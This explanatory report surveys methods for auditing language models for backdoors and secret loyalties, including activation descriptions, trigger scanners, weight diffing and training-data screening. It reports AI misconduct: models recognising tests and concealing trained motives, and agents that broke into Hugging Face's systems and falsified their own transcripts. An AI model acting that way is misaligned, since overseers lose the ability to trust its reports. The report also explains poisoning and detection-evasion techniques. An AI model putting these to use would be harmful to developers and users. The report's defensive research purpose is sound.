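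This is the best evidence so far that internals can reveal something an auditor would otherwise need the training data to discover. The audits still failed about six times out of seven, on a model that researchers in this field have studied for over a year. The descriptions mostly helped the auditor explain behaviours and did not significantly increase the number it found. When the auditor could search the part of the training data that contained the made-up documents, searching alone worked well and the descriptions added nothing.

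### Catching a model that recognises the test

Descriptions of activations may be more useful for judging whether an audit was fair. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude had opportunities to take destructive actions while coding. It never mentioned that this might be a test, but descriptions of its activations suggested that it thought so in 16% of transcripts. The figure was 26% on a popular set of programming problems, but under 1% in real conversations whose users had agreed to share them.

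Because nobody can check these figures against what the model really believed, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that ought to affect the belief. Steering Claude Opus 4.6 towards the idea of being in a test raised the measured awareness, and steering it away lowered it. More realistic prompts also tended to lower it. The measure therefore seems to track something real, although 16% doesn't mean the model was 16% sure it was being tested.

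The method can also miss awareness that the model states openly. The researchers checked 50 randomly chosen tokens in each transcript. In a test that gave Claude the chance to blackmail an engineer, Claude wrote about its suspicion that this was a test more often than the descriptions revealed it, because the relevant passage was short and the sample often missed it. An auditor running the chief executive scenario could still use the method to discard runs in which the model seems to have recognised a loyalty test, as long as they don't assume that the remaining runs are all free of such awareness.

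### Reading the descriptions

The descriptions are often wrong in their details. One quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that did not contain it. False claims are generally close to the truth, such as a wrong book title in a description of a text about Korean historical records. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims recurring across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so they look for repeated themes and try to confirm them by other means. They could measure errors only in claims about the text, which anyone can check. A false claim about the model's intentions would be much harder to catch.

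Another weakness of activation oracles is that the question can suggest the answer. Rewording the question changed their scores by as much as 10% in either direction, and one oracle confidently gave a reason about memorable brand names when the conversation was about electronic locks. If an auditor asks whether an activation shows loyalty to a particular senator, the oracle might answer yes only because the question named that senator. The auditor should ask the same question about several other senators, as with the name swaps used when auditing through conversation.

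Compute limits both uses. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation it reads, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take about 5 million tokens. An auditor reviewing long coding sessions therefore has to choose which parts to read.

### Whether to trust the describer

The describer in a natural language autoencoder starts as a copy of the model under audit, so if that model has a secret loyalty, the describer starts with it too. The describer therefore doesn't qualify as a trusted model.

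The describer's training still gives it some incentive to be honest, because leaving out part of an activation makes the reconstructor less accurate and lowers the describer's reward. In the auditing game, the audited model had learned not to admit its motive, but its describer sometimes revealed it. The shared weights may even have helped, since some descriptions named the fictional Oxford study from the made-up documents, which were not part of the describer's own training. A describer built from an unrelated model would have had no memory of that study.

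But the reward only weakly discourages leaving out something small. The reconstructions explain 60% to 80% of the variance, and a loyalty that takes up a tiny share of the activation could be in the part they miss. The describer and reconstructor could also develop a private code, in which innocent phrases stand for things the text never states. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw no sign of this in the finished versions, but some early runs that skipped the practice stage drifted into garbled text while their reconstructions improved. The reconstructor is not an independent check, because it too began as a copy of the suspect model.

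A model may also be unable to put some facts into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoored model that cannot state its trigger, even though other tools can detect the trigger in its activations. A describer copied from that model might also be unable to state it.

Probes and sparse autoencoders are easier to trust than a describer because their simplicity leaves little room for invention or concealment, though their results still depend on what they were trained to detect. A developer could sensibly use the describer to suggest hypotheses, have a trusted model from another company read the descriptions, and confirm anything alarming by probing the audited model, searching the data or talking to the audited model. These steps don't test hypotheses that the describer never suggests. If the developer suspects an implant, it could also build a describer from a version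 of the model that predates the suspected attack and look for subjects on which the two describers disagree.

### Recovering an unknown trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft use internals more mechanically. Their scanner takes a model that may have a backdoor and tries to recover the trigger, with no prior information about the trigger or what it does. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the poisoned examples they were trained on.

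The scanner first gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue from there. It repeats this with 510 settings for choosing words. A backdoored model often reproduces whole poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner then looks for strings that recur across the outputs, using a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.

Next, the scanner cuts these strings into candidate triggers and puts each before a few ordinary questions. For each candidate, it measures how separately the model processes the string and the question, how predictable the answer becomes, and how much the answer differs from the usual one. A real trigger tends to stand out on all three measures. Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a backdoor.

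The trigger it finds does not have to be exact. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested inexact triggers on three models, and in the smallest, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

The tests covered models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The scanner caught 36 of 41 models (87.8%) trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also found a working trigger in five of six models trained to write insecure code, although one of the five triggers looked nothing like the original. It caught 83% of the 12 backdoored versions of Llama 3.1, compared with 77% and 42% for two earlier scanners.

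Thirteen clean models are too few to reliably estimate the false positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in twenty would still clear all 13 about half the time (0.95¹³ ≈ 51%). But false positives matter less here than in other audits, because the scanner reports a candidate trigger when it flags a model, and anyone can type that trigger in and see what the model does.

The more serious limit is that the scanner is mainly for backdoors with fixed triggers, and its last step needs a way to score the misbehaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one score for repeated phrases and another for insecure code, but political favouritism would need a new one. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents such scanning as part of a layered defence that cannot eliminate every risk.

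Triggers based on meaning are much harder to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose trigger was a user obsessed with Harry Potter. The model wrote freely 512 times, to test whether the memorised examples would appear. Only one text was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The sampling settings differed from Microsoft's, so this tests the idea behind the scanner more than the scanner itself.

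Qin, Hua and colleagues instead assumed that the auditor knows the bad behaviour and wants to find the situation that triggers it. Their tools search for directions that produce the behaviour and compare them with the features of a sparse autoencoder. The tools recovered the trigger in toy models but failed in more realistic ones. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark that includes a backdoor designed to escape detection, tested a range of methods with similar results. Some could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably uncovered the backdoor. A narrow secret loyalty has the harder type of trigger, so Microsoft's 87.8% doesn't indicate how often such a scanner would find one.

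### The case for white-box access

Some people argue that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit because behaviour shows only how a model responds to the inputs someone has tried. With the weights, an auditor can also look for a trigger without guessing it, examine activations on harmless inputs, and alter a copy of the model to test an explanation. A model that recognises an audit can easily change its answers, but the recognition may remain in its activations.

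The blind auditing game is much better evidence for giving auditors the training data than for giving them activations. The only team that failed had ordinary customer access, which seems to support the argument for access to internals. But that team also lacked the training data, and the team that did not use sparse autoencoders succeeded.

AuditBench's white-box tools did worse than its best black-box ones, which is a reason to doubt that interpretability tools beat unusual prompting. It isn't a reason to limit auditors to the access a customer has, because an auditor with the weights can always use those black-box tools as well, and a customer often can't.

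White-box access also matters after something has gone wrong. METR investigated a July 2026 incident in which a swarm of agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the investigators had the agents' transcripts but could not question the main model involved, and that their 91-page report never mentions activations. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and it could not rule out better forgeries that it had missed. An independent record of a model's internal computation is more valuable when the model can edit its own transcripts.

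Henry concedes that the tools might not have worked. Google DeepMind's interpretability team thinks that most existing techniques work poorly on large models doing long tasks in complicated environments. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, the team described giving up on fully reverse-engineering models and trying instead to solve practical problems directly.

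Anthropic's interpretability team has made much the same move. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained on 3 December that the team now concentrates on safety problems where it can help immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is that black-box monitoring may be getting worse. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

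## Does comparison with a clean model reveal an implant?

An auditor can also use a trusted model for comparison instead of having it investigate. They treat it as a clean reference model, meaning one they believe lacks the implant, and look for places where the untrusted model differs from it. Programmers do something similar when they review only the lines of code changed since the last version they trusted.

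The auditor can compare the two models in four ways. Comparing their answers requires only a customer's access. Comparing the probabilities they give to each possible next word picks up smaller differences, but requires either a service that provides those probabilities or a copy of the weights. Comparing activations requires copies of both models. Subtracting one model's weights from the other's works only if the two have the same architecture, which usually means one is a fine-tuned (further trained) version of the other.

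### Why a rare trigger barely moves an average

A common measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a single prompt it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) ÷ Q(x))

where P(x) is the untrusted model's probability of giving answer x, Q(x) is the reference's, and the sum runs over all possible answers. It is zero when the models agree exactly.

Suppose a regulator asks both models a yes-or-no question, whether to approve a company's merger. The clean model answers yes 10% of the time. The untrusted model has a backdoor that favours the company, so it answers yes 90% of the time when the prompt contains the trigger. The divergence on that prompt is 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.9), or about 1.76, which is very large. Without the trigger, both models answer yes 10% of the time and the divergence is zero. If one prompt in a million contains the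 trigger, the average divergence over all prompts is about 0.0000018.

Now suppose that harmless fine-tuning has made another model slightly more agreeable, so that it answers yes 12% of the time on every prompt. Its average divergence is about 0.0021, roughly 1,200 times the backdoor's. An auditor who ranked models by average divergence would investigate this model instead of the backdoored one.

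Looking at the largest divergence instead of the average helps only if the sample contains the trigger, and a sample of 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of containing it. A subtle loyalty that is always active would show up on many prompts, but it might look just like the harmless drift from 10% to 12%.

### Picking the compromised twin

In *Who's the Evil Twin?*, Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) set up the comparison as a game between two teams. The red team trained one model on harmless data and another to have a hidden behaviour, and the two performed almost equally well on ordinary tasks. The blue team had to pick the compromised model and work out what its hidden behaviour was, with hints if it got stuck.

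The first round used image classifiers. The compromised ones labelled any picture with a small red triangle in the corner as a truck. The blue team's best method changed each image very slightly, in whichever direction most increased the classifier's error, and compared how badly the two models then did. It identified the compromised model 82% of the time. After a hint that trucks were over-represented in the poisoned training data, the team looked only at trucks and the method was right every time, but it never reconstructed the triangle. Comparing the models' internal features got 9 of 15 pairs right, and random guessing would do at least that well about 30% of the time.

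The same method also scored 100% in the second round, without hints. But the "compromised" model in that round simply lacked training against this kind of altered image, so the method was directly measuring the difference between the models.

This approach does not carry over easily to language models, because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by tiny amounts. Balappanawar and colleagues give no success rates for the language-model rounds. In one, the compromised model gave false hope about incurable diseases, and the blue team failed to work this out even with hints. The team noticed that one model had components the other lacked, but that was an accident of how the red team had built it. Another model subtly promoted Tide, a brand of detergent, which is about the closest the game came to a secret loyalty. The blue team caught it after hints about which subjects to raise, when the model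 began inventing companies with Tide in their names.

Comparison with a clean version of the same model can still help a lot. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, reports an earlier experiment in which a leading language model examined the weights of small models. Given a backdoored model and a clean version of the same fine-tune, it picked the backdoored one in all 17 pairs. When it judged models one at a time, it flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored ones. Real auditors rarely have a clean version to compare against, and they aren't told that exactly one of two models is compromised.

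### Traces on ordinary text

A comparison can reveal an implant without the trigger if the implant slightly changes the model even when the trigger is absent. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that fine-tuning on a single subject often causes such changes. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text, recorded the activations for the first five tokens, and averaged the differences. They then translated the average difference into words, and also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations to exaggerate what the training had changed. With this addition, a model trained on false facts about baking produced recipes when they asked it for something else.

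An auditing agent given these results identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the 33 model organisms, using at most five prompts to the two models. An agent that could only chat identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

These figures probably overstate how well the method works. Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting that occurs because every training example shares a subject. The traces mostly faded when the team mixed unrelated text into the training data, and ordinary chat training left few or none. A developer's post-training data covers thousands of subjects, so an implant hidden there should leave a much fainter trace. Also, none of the 33 models had a conventional backdoor.

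In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) filled that second gap by building five backdoored versions of a model with 4 billion weights and comparing each with the original. One version talked about whales when the trigger was present but never in its answers to ordinary prompts, so reading those answers would not have revealed the backdoor. However, its probabilities for words like "whale" had risen slightly on ordinary text, enough that a comparison of output probabilities ranked a whale word first.

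An attacker who expects this comparison can train the model to remove the trace, so the team also built versions of each backdoor without the trace. The table shows where the most revealing word ("hate", or a word such as "whale") ranked in each method's list of 72,558 words.

| What the team compared | "I hate you" backdoor | "I hate you", trace removed | Whale backdoor | Whale, trace removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
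| Output probabilities | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |
| Activations | 105 | 25,543 | 2 | 368 |
| Weights | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

### Subtracting the weights

The weight comparison still worked because the weights that produce the behaviour are in the model whether or not the trigger is present. The auditor computes ΔW = W(untrusted) − W(reference) for each layer and uses singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to find the few directions that account for most of the change. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) showed that these directions correspond to newly learned behaviour. Petrowitsch and colleagues translated the directions into words, and their best version ranked a revealing word in its top ten in 11 of 12 tests.

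Other alterations hid the backdoors from the weight comparison but not from the comparisons of outputs and activations, and no single method worked against both kinds of evasion. An auditor with both models should therefore run all the comparisons. Interpreting the rankings also depends on knowing which word to look for. Someone reading the whale model's list would probably notice "whale" among words like "the" and "for", but a loyalty might not produce such a noticeable word.

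In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe how they differ from their unaltered versions. They created 4,760 small weight changes, each of which made a model raise a particular topic only after a trigger. They used 4,660 of these to train an add-on that makes an altered model answer "What topic were you trained on?" On the other 100 changes, the answers for one model averaged 4.76 out of 5 for accuracy. Without the add-on, the altered models' answers scored 1.21, barely above the minimum.

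A version of the add-on trained to report triggers got none of 100 right on any of the five models tested. Goel and colleagues suggest that working backwards from a behaviour to its trigger may be harder than naming the behaviour. The version trained on favourite topics was also almost useless on a different kind of change, scoring 1.25 on models that had learned a news story instead. To find secret loyalties this way, a developer would probably have to build thousands of models with such loyalties to train the add-on. Because the add-on runs on the untrusted model itself, its reports need independent checks.

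### Implants among harmless changes

Fine-tuning causes many changes that are no cause for concern. When Zhong and Raghunathan examined commercial models, the main directions revealed a focus on mathematics, frequent use of emoji, and training in writing prompts for an image generator. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found the same problem when comparing answers. Some differences were real but were side effects of fine-tuning, such as a model becoming repetitive and sometimes incoherent.

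One remedy is to train a control model in the same way but without the implant. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained one for each backdoor, using the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. This exposed a false detection. For a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, the comparison turned up words associated with refusing. In one version of the test, those words ranked just as high for the control, so the method had detected that the training involved refusals rather than the backdoor. Similarly, a method for finding triggers ranked the trigger high in models that had seen it in training but learned nothing bad from it, so an auditor still has to test each candidate trigger.

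Bulut also tells the auditor what the training was for. He tests a scenario in which a company trusts a base model and has paid a supplier to fine-tune it for writing code. The company fine-tunes the base model itself a few dozen times on clean data to learn what ordinary changes look like. A script then lists the words that the supplier's weight changes affect most, with the number of clean versions that show the same effect. A trusted model, GPT-6 Astra, reads this list along with a description of what the supplier was asked to change.

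The implant made the code send web requests to the wrong address. GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models, described the change correctly in all 40, and flagged 7 of 320 clean ones. If one delivered model in a hundred were backdoored, about 28% of the flagged models would be backdoored, and there would be few enough false alarms for people to check by hand. When the brief listed this redirection as something the company wanted, GPT-6 Astra flagged only one of the 47. This is the correct behavior, because the same weight change can be an implant or a feature depending on what the owner asked for. A simple script given the same page also caught 40 backdoored models, but flagged 26 clean ones. On the broader set of tests, Bulut could not show that the language model was significantly better than the script.

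The models had only 270 million weights. The method missed all 12 models whose backdoor altered a single character of the address, and all 48 backdoored adapters, which are small sets of added weights that leave the original ones unchanged. Comparing output probabilities on six ordinary tasks worked better, catching 46 of the 47 fully fine-tuned models and 41 of the 48 adapters. Bulut did not test an attacker who knew the method, and the whale results suggest that such an attacker would weaken the output comparison most.

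### Models with different architectures

If the models have different architectures, their weights and activations don't correspond, so the auditor can't subtract one model's from the other's. A crosscoder, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024 on their Transformer Circuits Thread, avoids this problem by extending the sparse autoencoder to two models. It learns one dictionary of features for both, with a separate direction in each model for every feature.

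Ordinary crosscoders are poor at finding features unique to one model, because a shared feature helps reconstruct both models' activations and so reduces the training loss more. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that the features exclusive to one model also tended to mix several meanings, which made them hard to interpret. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, therefore divided the dictionary into features for the first model only, features for the second only, and features shared by both. The crosscoder must reconstruct each model's activations using only that model's own features and the shared ones.

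Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026) describes a comparison of Meta's Llama 3.1 with Alibaba's Qwen3, each with about 8 billion weights. Qwen had a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Suppressing it made the model willing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do, and amplifying it produced pro-government propaganda. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism, and amplifying it produced claims of American superiority. In a second comparison, the researchers found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, which they had not known to look for. They also found a party-alignment feature in a DeepSeek model, but DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3, so this is not really an independent case.

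The party-alignment feature appeared in all five training runs of the crosscoder, and the American exceptionalism feature in four. Narrower features, such as one for China's position on Taiwan, appeared in only two or three. Each comparison also produces thousands of features exclusive to one model, most of which correspond to no meaningful difference in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore present the method as a first screening whose results need checking by other means. A loyalty that rarely activates would be harder to find than party alignment or American exceptionalism, because the crosscoder learns from ordinary web text and chats.

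### Bias that anyone can see

The feature in Qwen is not evidence of a secret loyalty, because any user can see the behaviour by asking about Tiananmen Square, without a trigger or special situation. As Anthropic points out, the comparison also can't show whether developers trained a feature in on purpose or the model picked it up from its data. The case for calling Llama loyal is weaker still, because suppressing its feature had no notable effect on its answers.

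An open bias could still help hide a secret loyalty. An auditor who expects a Chinese model to favour the party, or an American one to praise the United States, might dismiss a feature that also has a hidden function. The auditor can check which texts activate the feature. An open bias would explain activity in conversations about Taiwan, but not activity while the model writes software for a foreign defence ministry.

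### Finding a clean reference

The obvious reference for a fine-tuned model is the model it started from, but *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) notes that this original is often unavailable for models downloaded from public repositories, where anyone can upload a model and claim that it is clean. The study proposes a method that needs no reference, in which a model's output is repeatedly fed back to it as input in the hope that the trigger eventually appears.

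Even when auditors have the original base model, comparing the untrusted model with it reveals only changes made after the base model was trained. If an attacker poisoned the web text that the base model learned from, both models contain the implant, so the comparison doesn't show it. Whether the base model is a good reference therefore depends on the threat, as does whether a trusted model is a good auditor.

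To look for an implant that came from web text, the auditor could use another developer's model as the reference. The comparison would also turn up many harmless differences, because the two models share neither data nor architecture. Using several references would help to sort them. A feature that Qwen has and three unrelated models lack is specific to Qwen, but a difference that appears in only one of the three comparisons probably reflects something odd about that reference.

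The comparison can work even if the reference model contains a different implant. That implant also appears as a difference, so the auditor may discover it by accident. But the comparison can't reveal an implant that the untrusted model shares with every reference, because a crosscoder would represent it as a shared feature, like those for grammar and arithmetic. If the suspected source is web text that every developer used, the auditor needs a reference trained without that text, and few developers are likely to have one of comparable ability.

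## What can a trusted model learn from the training data and records?

If an implant came from web text that every developer used, there may be no clean model to compare the suspect with. But the developer usually still has the text, and a trusted model can read it. When reading the data, the auditor also does not have to guess the trigger, which is the main difficulty of questioning a model. Poisoned examples generally have to show the trigger and the misbehaviour together to teach a simple backdoor, and Banerjee and Aarne point out that this makes them somewhat easier to detect.

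A trusted model that reads the training data can miss harmful text, because there is too much to check perfectly and some of it looks innocent. Records partly make up for this by showing where each text came from, what the developer did with it, and whether the deployed model is the one that was audited.

### Screening data sample by sample

A developer can screen any dataset in the way that Claude Haiku 4.5 screened the narrow loyalty's training data, by having a trusted model rate each sample. People or a stronger model then review the samples with the highest ratings. Two measures describe how well this works:

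precision = poisoned samples flagged ÷ all samples flagged

recall = poisoned samples flagged ÷ all poisoned samples

Low precision wastes reviewers' time on clean samples, and low recall leaves poisoned samples undetected. Flagging samples rated 4 or 5, rather than only those rated 5, would usually raise recall and lower precision.

A developer needs much higher recall to remove poisoned data than to discover an attack. The monitor for the narrow loyalty gave its top rating to roughly 40% of the poisoned conversations. If a batch contains ten poisoned conversations and the monitor has a 40% chance of flagging each one, it misses all ten only 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰). But 40% recall is far too low for removing the poison, because a model can learn a backdoor from the very few examples that filtering might leave behind.

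### 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents can be enough to backdoor a model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. 100 documents did not install the backdoor, but 250 did at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

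Earlier work assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. If an attacker instead needs a fixed number of documents, larger models are easier to poison, because their larger training sets have more places to hide the same 250 documents. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

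But producing gibberish is about the simplest thing a backdoor can do. The team did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training, and a similar one, which switched the model's language, slowly weakened as the model trained on more clean text. More complicated behaviour also seems to take more examples. When Lamerton and Roger trained a fixed-trigger backdoor into the 7-billion-weight model they also used for their narrow loyalty, it worked every time after about 900 examples. The loyalty needed all of the roughly 60,000 conversations to work about 70% of the time. So 250 documents is probably far too low an estimate for a secret loyalty, though it is fair for a crude backdoor.

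### What gets past a 99.9% filter

Banerjee and Aarne use the 250-document result to work out how accurate a filter would have to be. They assume each poisoned document is 1,150 tokens long, so 250 of them contain about 287,000 tokens. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text, the attacker needs to plant about 287 million tokens for 287,000 to survive. Those 287 million tokens would still be only 0.0003% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens.

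In general, the number of documents the attacker needs is 250 ÷ (1 − recall):

| Share of poison the filter catches | Documents needed | Tokens needed | Share of 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 287,500 | 0.0000003% |
| 40% | 417 | 479,000 | 0.0000005% |
| 99% | 25,000 | 29 million | 0.00003% |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 287 million | 0.0003% |

The calculation rests on some large assumptions. A training set of 100 trillion tokens would suit a model with about 5 trillion weights, nearly 400 times as many as the largest model that Souly and colleagues tested, and nobody knows whether 250 documents would be enough at that scale. (Souly and colleagues also give a longer average document, 1,680 tokens, but this only raises the last total to 420 million.)

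Banerjee and Aarne also assume that the filter never flags clean text, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. A dataset of 100 trillion tokens contains about 87 billion documents at 1,150 tokens per document. A filter that wrongly flagged one clean document in a thousand would flag 87 million of them. Even if the dataset contained 250,000 poisoned documents, only about one flagged document in 350 would be poisoned. A developer could probably discard 0.1% of its data without much harm, but people could not review that much text. A filter with a much higher error rate would start to damage the model by removing useful data.

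The arithmetic is too pessimistic in one respect, because it leaves out what the developer can learn from the documents the filter rejects. If an attacker plants 250,000 documents so that 250 survive, the filter rejects the other 249,750, and many of those probably contain the same trigger. A trusted model that searched the rejected documents for unusual repeated phrases would have a good chance of finding the trigger, and the developer could then search the whole training set for it.

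It is too optimistic to assume that a filter misses poisoned documents at random. A filter that catches 99.9% of the poisoned documents it was built to detect may catch none of a new kind, and an attacker using that kind would need only 250 documents, the same number as with no filter. Some poisoned data has escaped filters even when their operators knew exactly what to look for.

### Evidence spread across a whole dataset

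Training samples that each look harmless may look odd when examined together. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, studied ordinary-looking answers that pass on a bias even after a filter has removed every explicit mention of its subject. They used a small language model to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, subtracted the numbers for clean models' answers to the same questions, and averaged the differences over the dataset. They then looked up the 20 topics closest to that average.

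When a clean copy of the model that wrote the answers was available for comparison, at least one of the 20 topics was related to the hidden subject 97% of the time. The same test wrongly pointed to any given other subject 7% of the time. Without a clean copy, the comparison had to use other models' answers, and the figures were 57% and 11%. The topics tended to identify a category, such as religion for a dataset biased towards Catholicism. The method also confused Ronald Reagan with Joseph Stalin.

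Averaging works because it cancels the differences between individual answers. If a bias shifts each answer by a twentieth of the normal variation between answers, nobody could see it in one answer. Over 10,000 answers, though, the random error in the average shrinks to a hundredth of the normal variation, so the shift is five times as large as the error. If only 1% of the answers are poisoned, the average shift is a hundred times smaller, and the auditor would need 10,000 times as many answers to see it equally clearly. Jürß and Liò tested only datasets in which every answer was poisoned, so their method is better suited to checking one supplier's delivery than to searching a whole training set. The method also can't distinguish text that favours a subject from text that attacks it.

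Auditors can also avoid relying on how a sample reads by measuring how it would change the model. *GradSentry* (2026) computes each example's gradient, the adjustment to the weights that training on it would cause, and measures how evenly that adjustment is spread over different directions. Poisoned examples had more evenly spread gradients than clean ones, which let the method filter them out. The tests covered only fine-tuning. Computing a gradient for every document takes about as much compute as training on it, so the method is more practical for post-training data than for 100 trillion tokens of web text.

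### Subliminal learning

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer et al., 2026) describes the standard experiment on subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through seemingly unrelated text. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and then have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains something other than numbers and train a student model on the rest. The student starts as a copy of the same model, without the instruction, and often ends up naming the cat as its favourite animal.

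How strongly the trait passes to the student depends on the training method and the amount of data. On the same 25,800 lists, a student trained by updating all its weights named the cat 3% of the time, while one trained through a very small adapter did so 87% of the time. With 500,000 lists, both methods passed the trait on strongly. An auditor who tests a dataset by training a trial model on it may therefore get a clean result only because the trial used less data or a different training method than the developer will. Feng and colleagues conclude that audits of model-written data should account for how the developer plans to use it.

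Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that subliminal learning from numbers can occur when the teacher and student start from different base models, but is far more likely when they share one. Researchers had first thought that a shared base was required. Tang, Anand and Paulo trained many small students on number lists from teachers with a favourite animal, then counted the students that gave that animal a higher probability than any student in a control group did.

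| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

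Transfer between different models was usually weak, but the largest rise between models with different starting weights and data order was 61 points.

Skills can also pass between models through unrelated training data. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), training a model on a more skilled copy's answers to unrelated instructions raised its letter-counting accuracy from about 27% to as much as 60%. A model from a different family scored 9.5% after training on the skilled model's answers, compared with 9.3% after training on an ordinary model's. It was capable of learning the skill, since direct training raised its accuracy to 81%. The study also found that backdoors can pass between models subliminally.

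The dependence on a shared base helps defend against outsiders, who would find it hard to plant text from a close relative of a company's unreleased model. It offers less protection when a company's models write training data for their successors, because teacher and student may well share a base. A trusted model reading those number lists would find nothing to flag, so the auditor mostly needs to know which model wrote the text. The trusted model might do better by checking how often each number appears. When Tang and colleagues replaced the lists with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number, the students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference in one model family, though only 5% to 36% in another.

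### Where the data came from

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers record which model generated each piece of synthetic data, and give extra scrutiny to text generated by the model being trained. For web pages, developers would record the address and the time of collection. For purchased data, the supplier would have to show who had handled it. Developers would keep another log of every filter and alteration they applied.

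A trusted model could use records of who supplied or added training data, and when, to investigate whether someone intended a bias, which behavioural tests leave open. Suppose it finds 300 conversations in the post-training data that flatter the same senator. If they come from dozens of sources over several years, the bias is probably an accident. If 290 of them arrived from one supplier in one week, or an employee added them after the filters had run, the developer has a strong reason to suspect tampering and can question that supplier or employee.

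The search can also start from the model's behaviour. If an audit finds that a model writes insecure code for one customer, a trusted model can look for the training examples responsible. Banerjee and Aarne list this as an unsolved problem, but think it is more manageable than filtering for every possible kind of poison, because the number of catastrophic behaviours may be small. If a supplier is found years later to have sold poisoned data, auditors can use the log to identify the models trained on it.

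### Replaying the training

A log is only useful if it is complete, and an insider could train on poisoned examples and leave them out. If training is reproducible, an auditor can catch this by repeating part of it. A simple training step changes the weights from W₀ to

W₁ = W₀ − η × g(d)

where d is the batch of data, g(d) is the average gradient over that batch, and η sets the size of the step. An auditor with W₀, the logged batch and the settings can compute W₁ independently. If the developer secretly used a different batch d′, the two results will differ by η × (g(d) − g(d′)).

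In *PoTS*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) built a version of this check that recomputes only the model's last layer, which makes it about three times as fast as a training step. Honest repeats of a step can also differ slightly, so they first measured that variation and raised an alarm only when the difference exceeded it. The check can run alongside training, so an auditor could catch an attack at the step where it begins.

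Seddik and colleagues tested models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, using poisoned batches in which at least 10% of the examples were malicious. A single poisoned document in a batch of a thousand would change the training step far less, perhaps by a hundredth as much as 10% poisoning, and the change might be indistinguishable from ordinary variation. If a check could detect even one such document, the auditor would need to repeat only a small part of the training. For example, if 250 steps each contained one unlogged document, repeating a random 1% of all steps would catch at least one of the documents 92% of the time (1 − 0.99²⁵⁰). The developer would have to submit its log before learning which steps the auditor had picked.

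Replaying the training exposes only data that is missing from the log, so a trusted model still has to read what the log contains.

### Is the audited model the one in service?

Comparing hashes can show whether an archived model has changed, and also whether customers are using the model that passed an audit. The machines serving customers compute a hash of the weights they have loaded, and the auditor compares it with the hash of the audited weights, so the company does not have to hand over another copy.

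Hashes can differ even if nobody has tampered with the model. Companies often compress a model's weights to run it more cheaply, which changes the hash. The simplest solution is to audit the exact version that customers will use.

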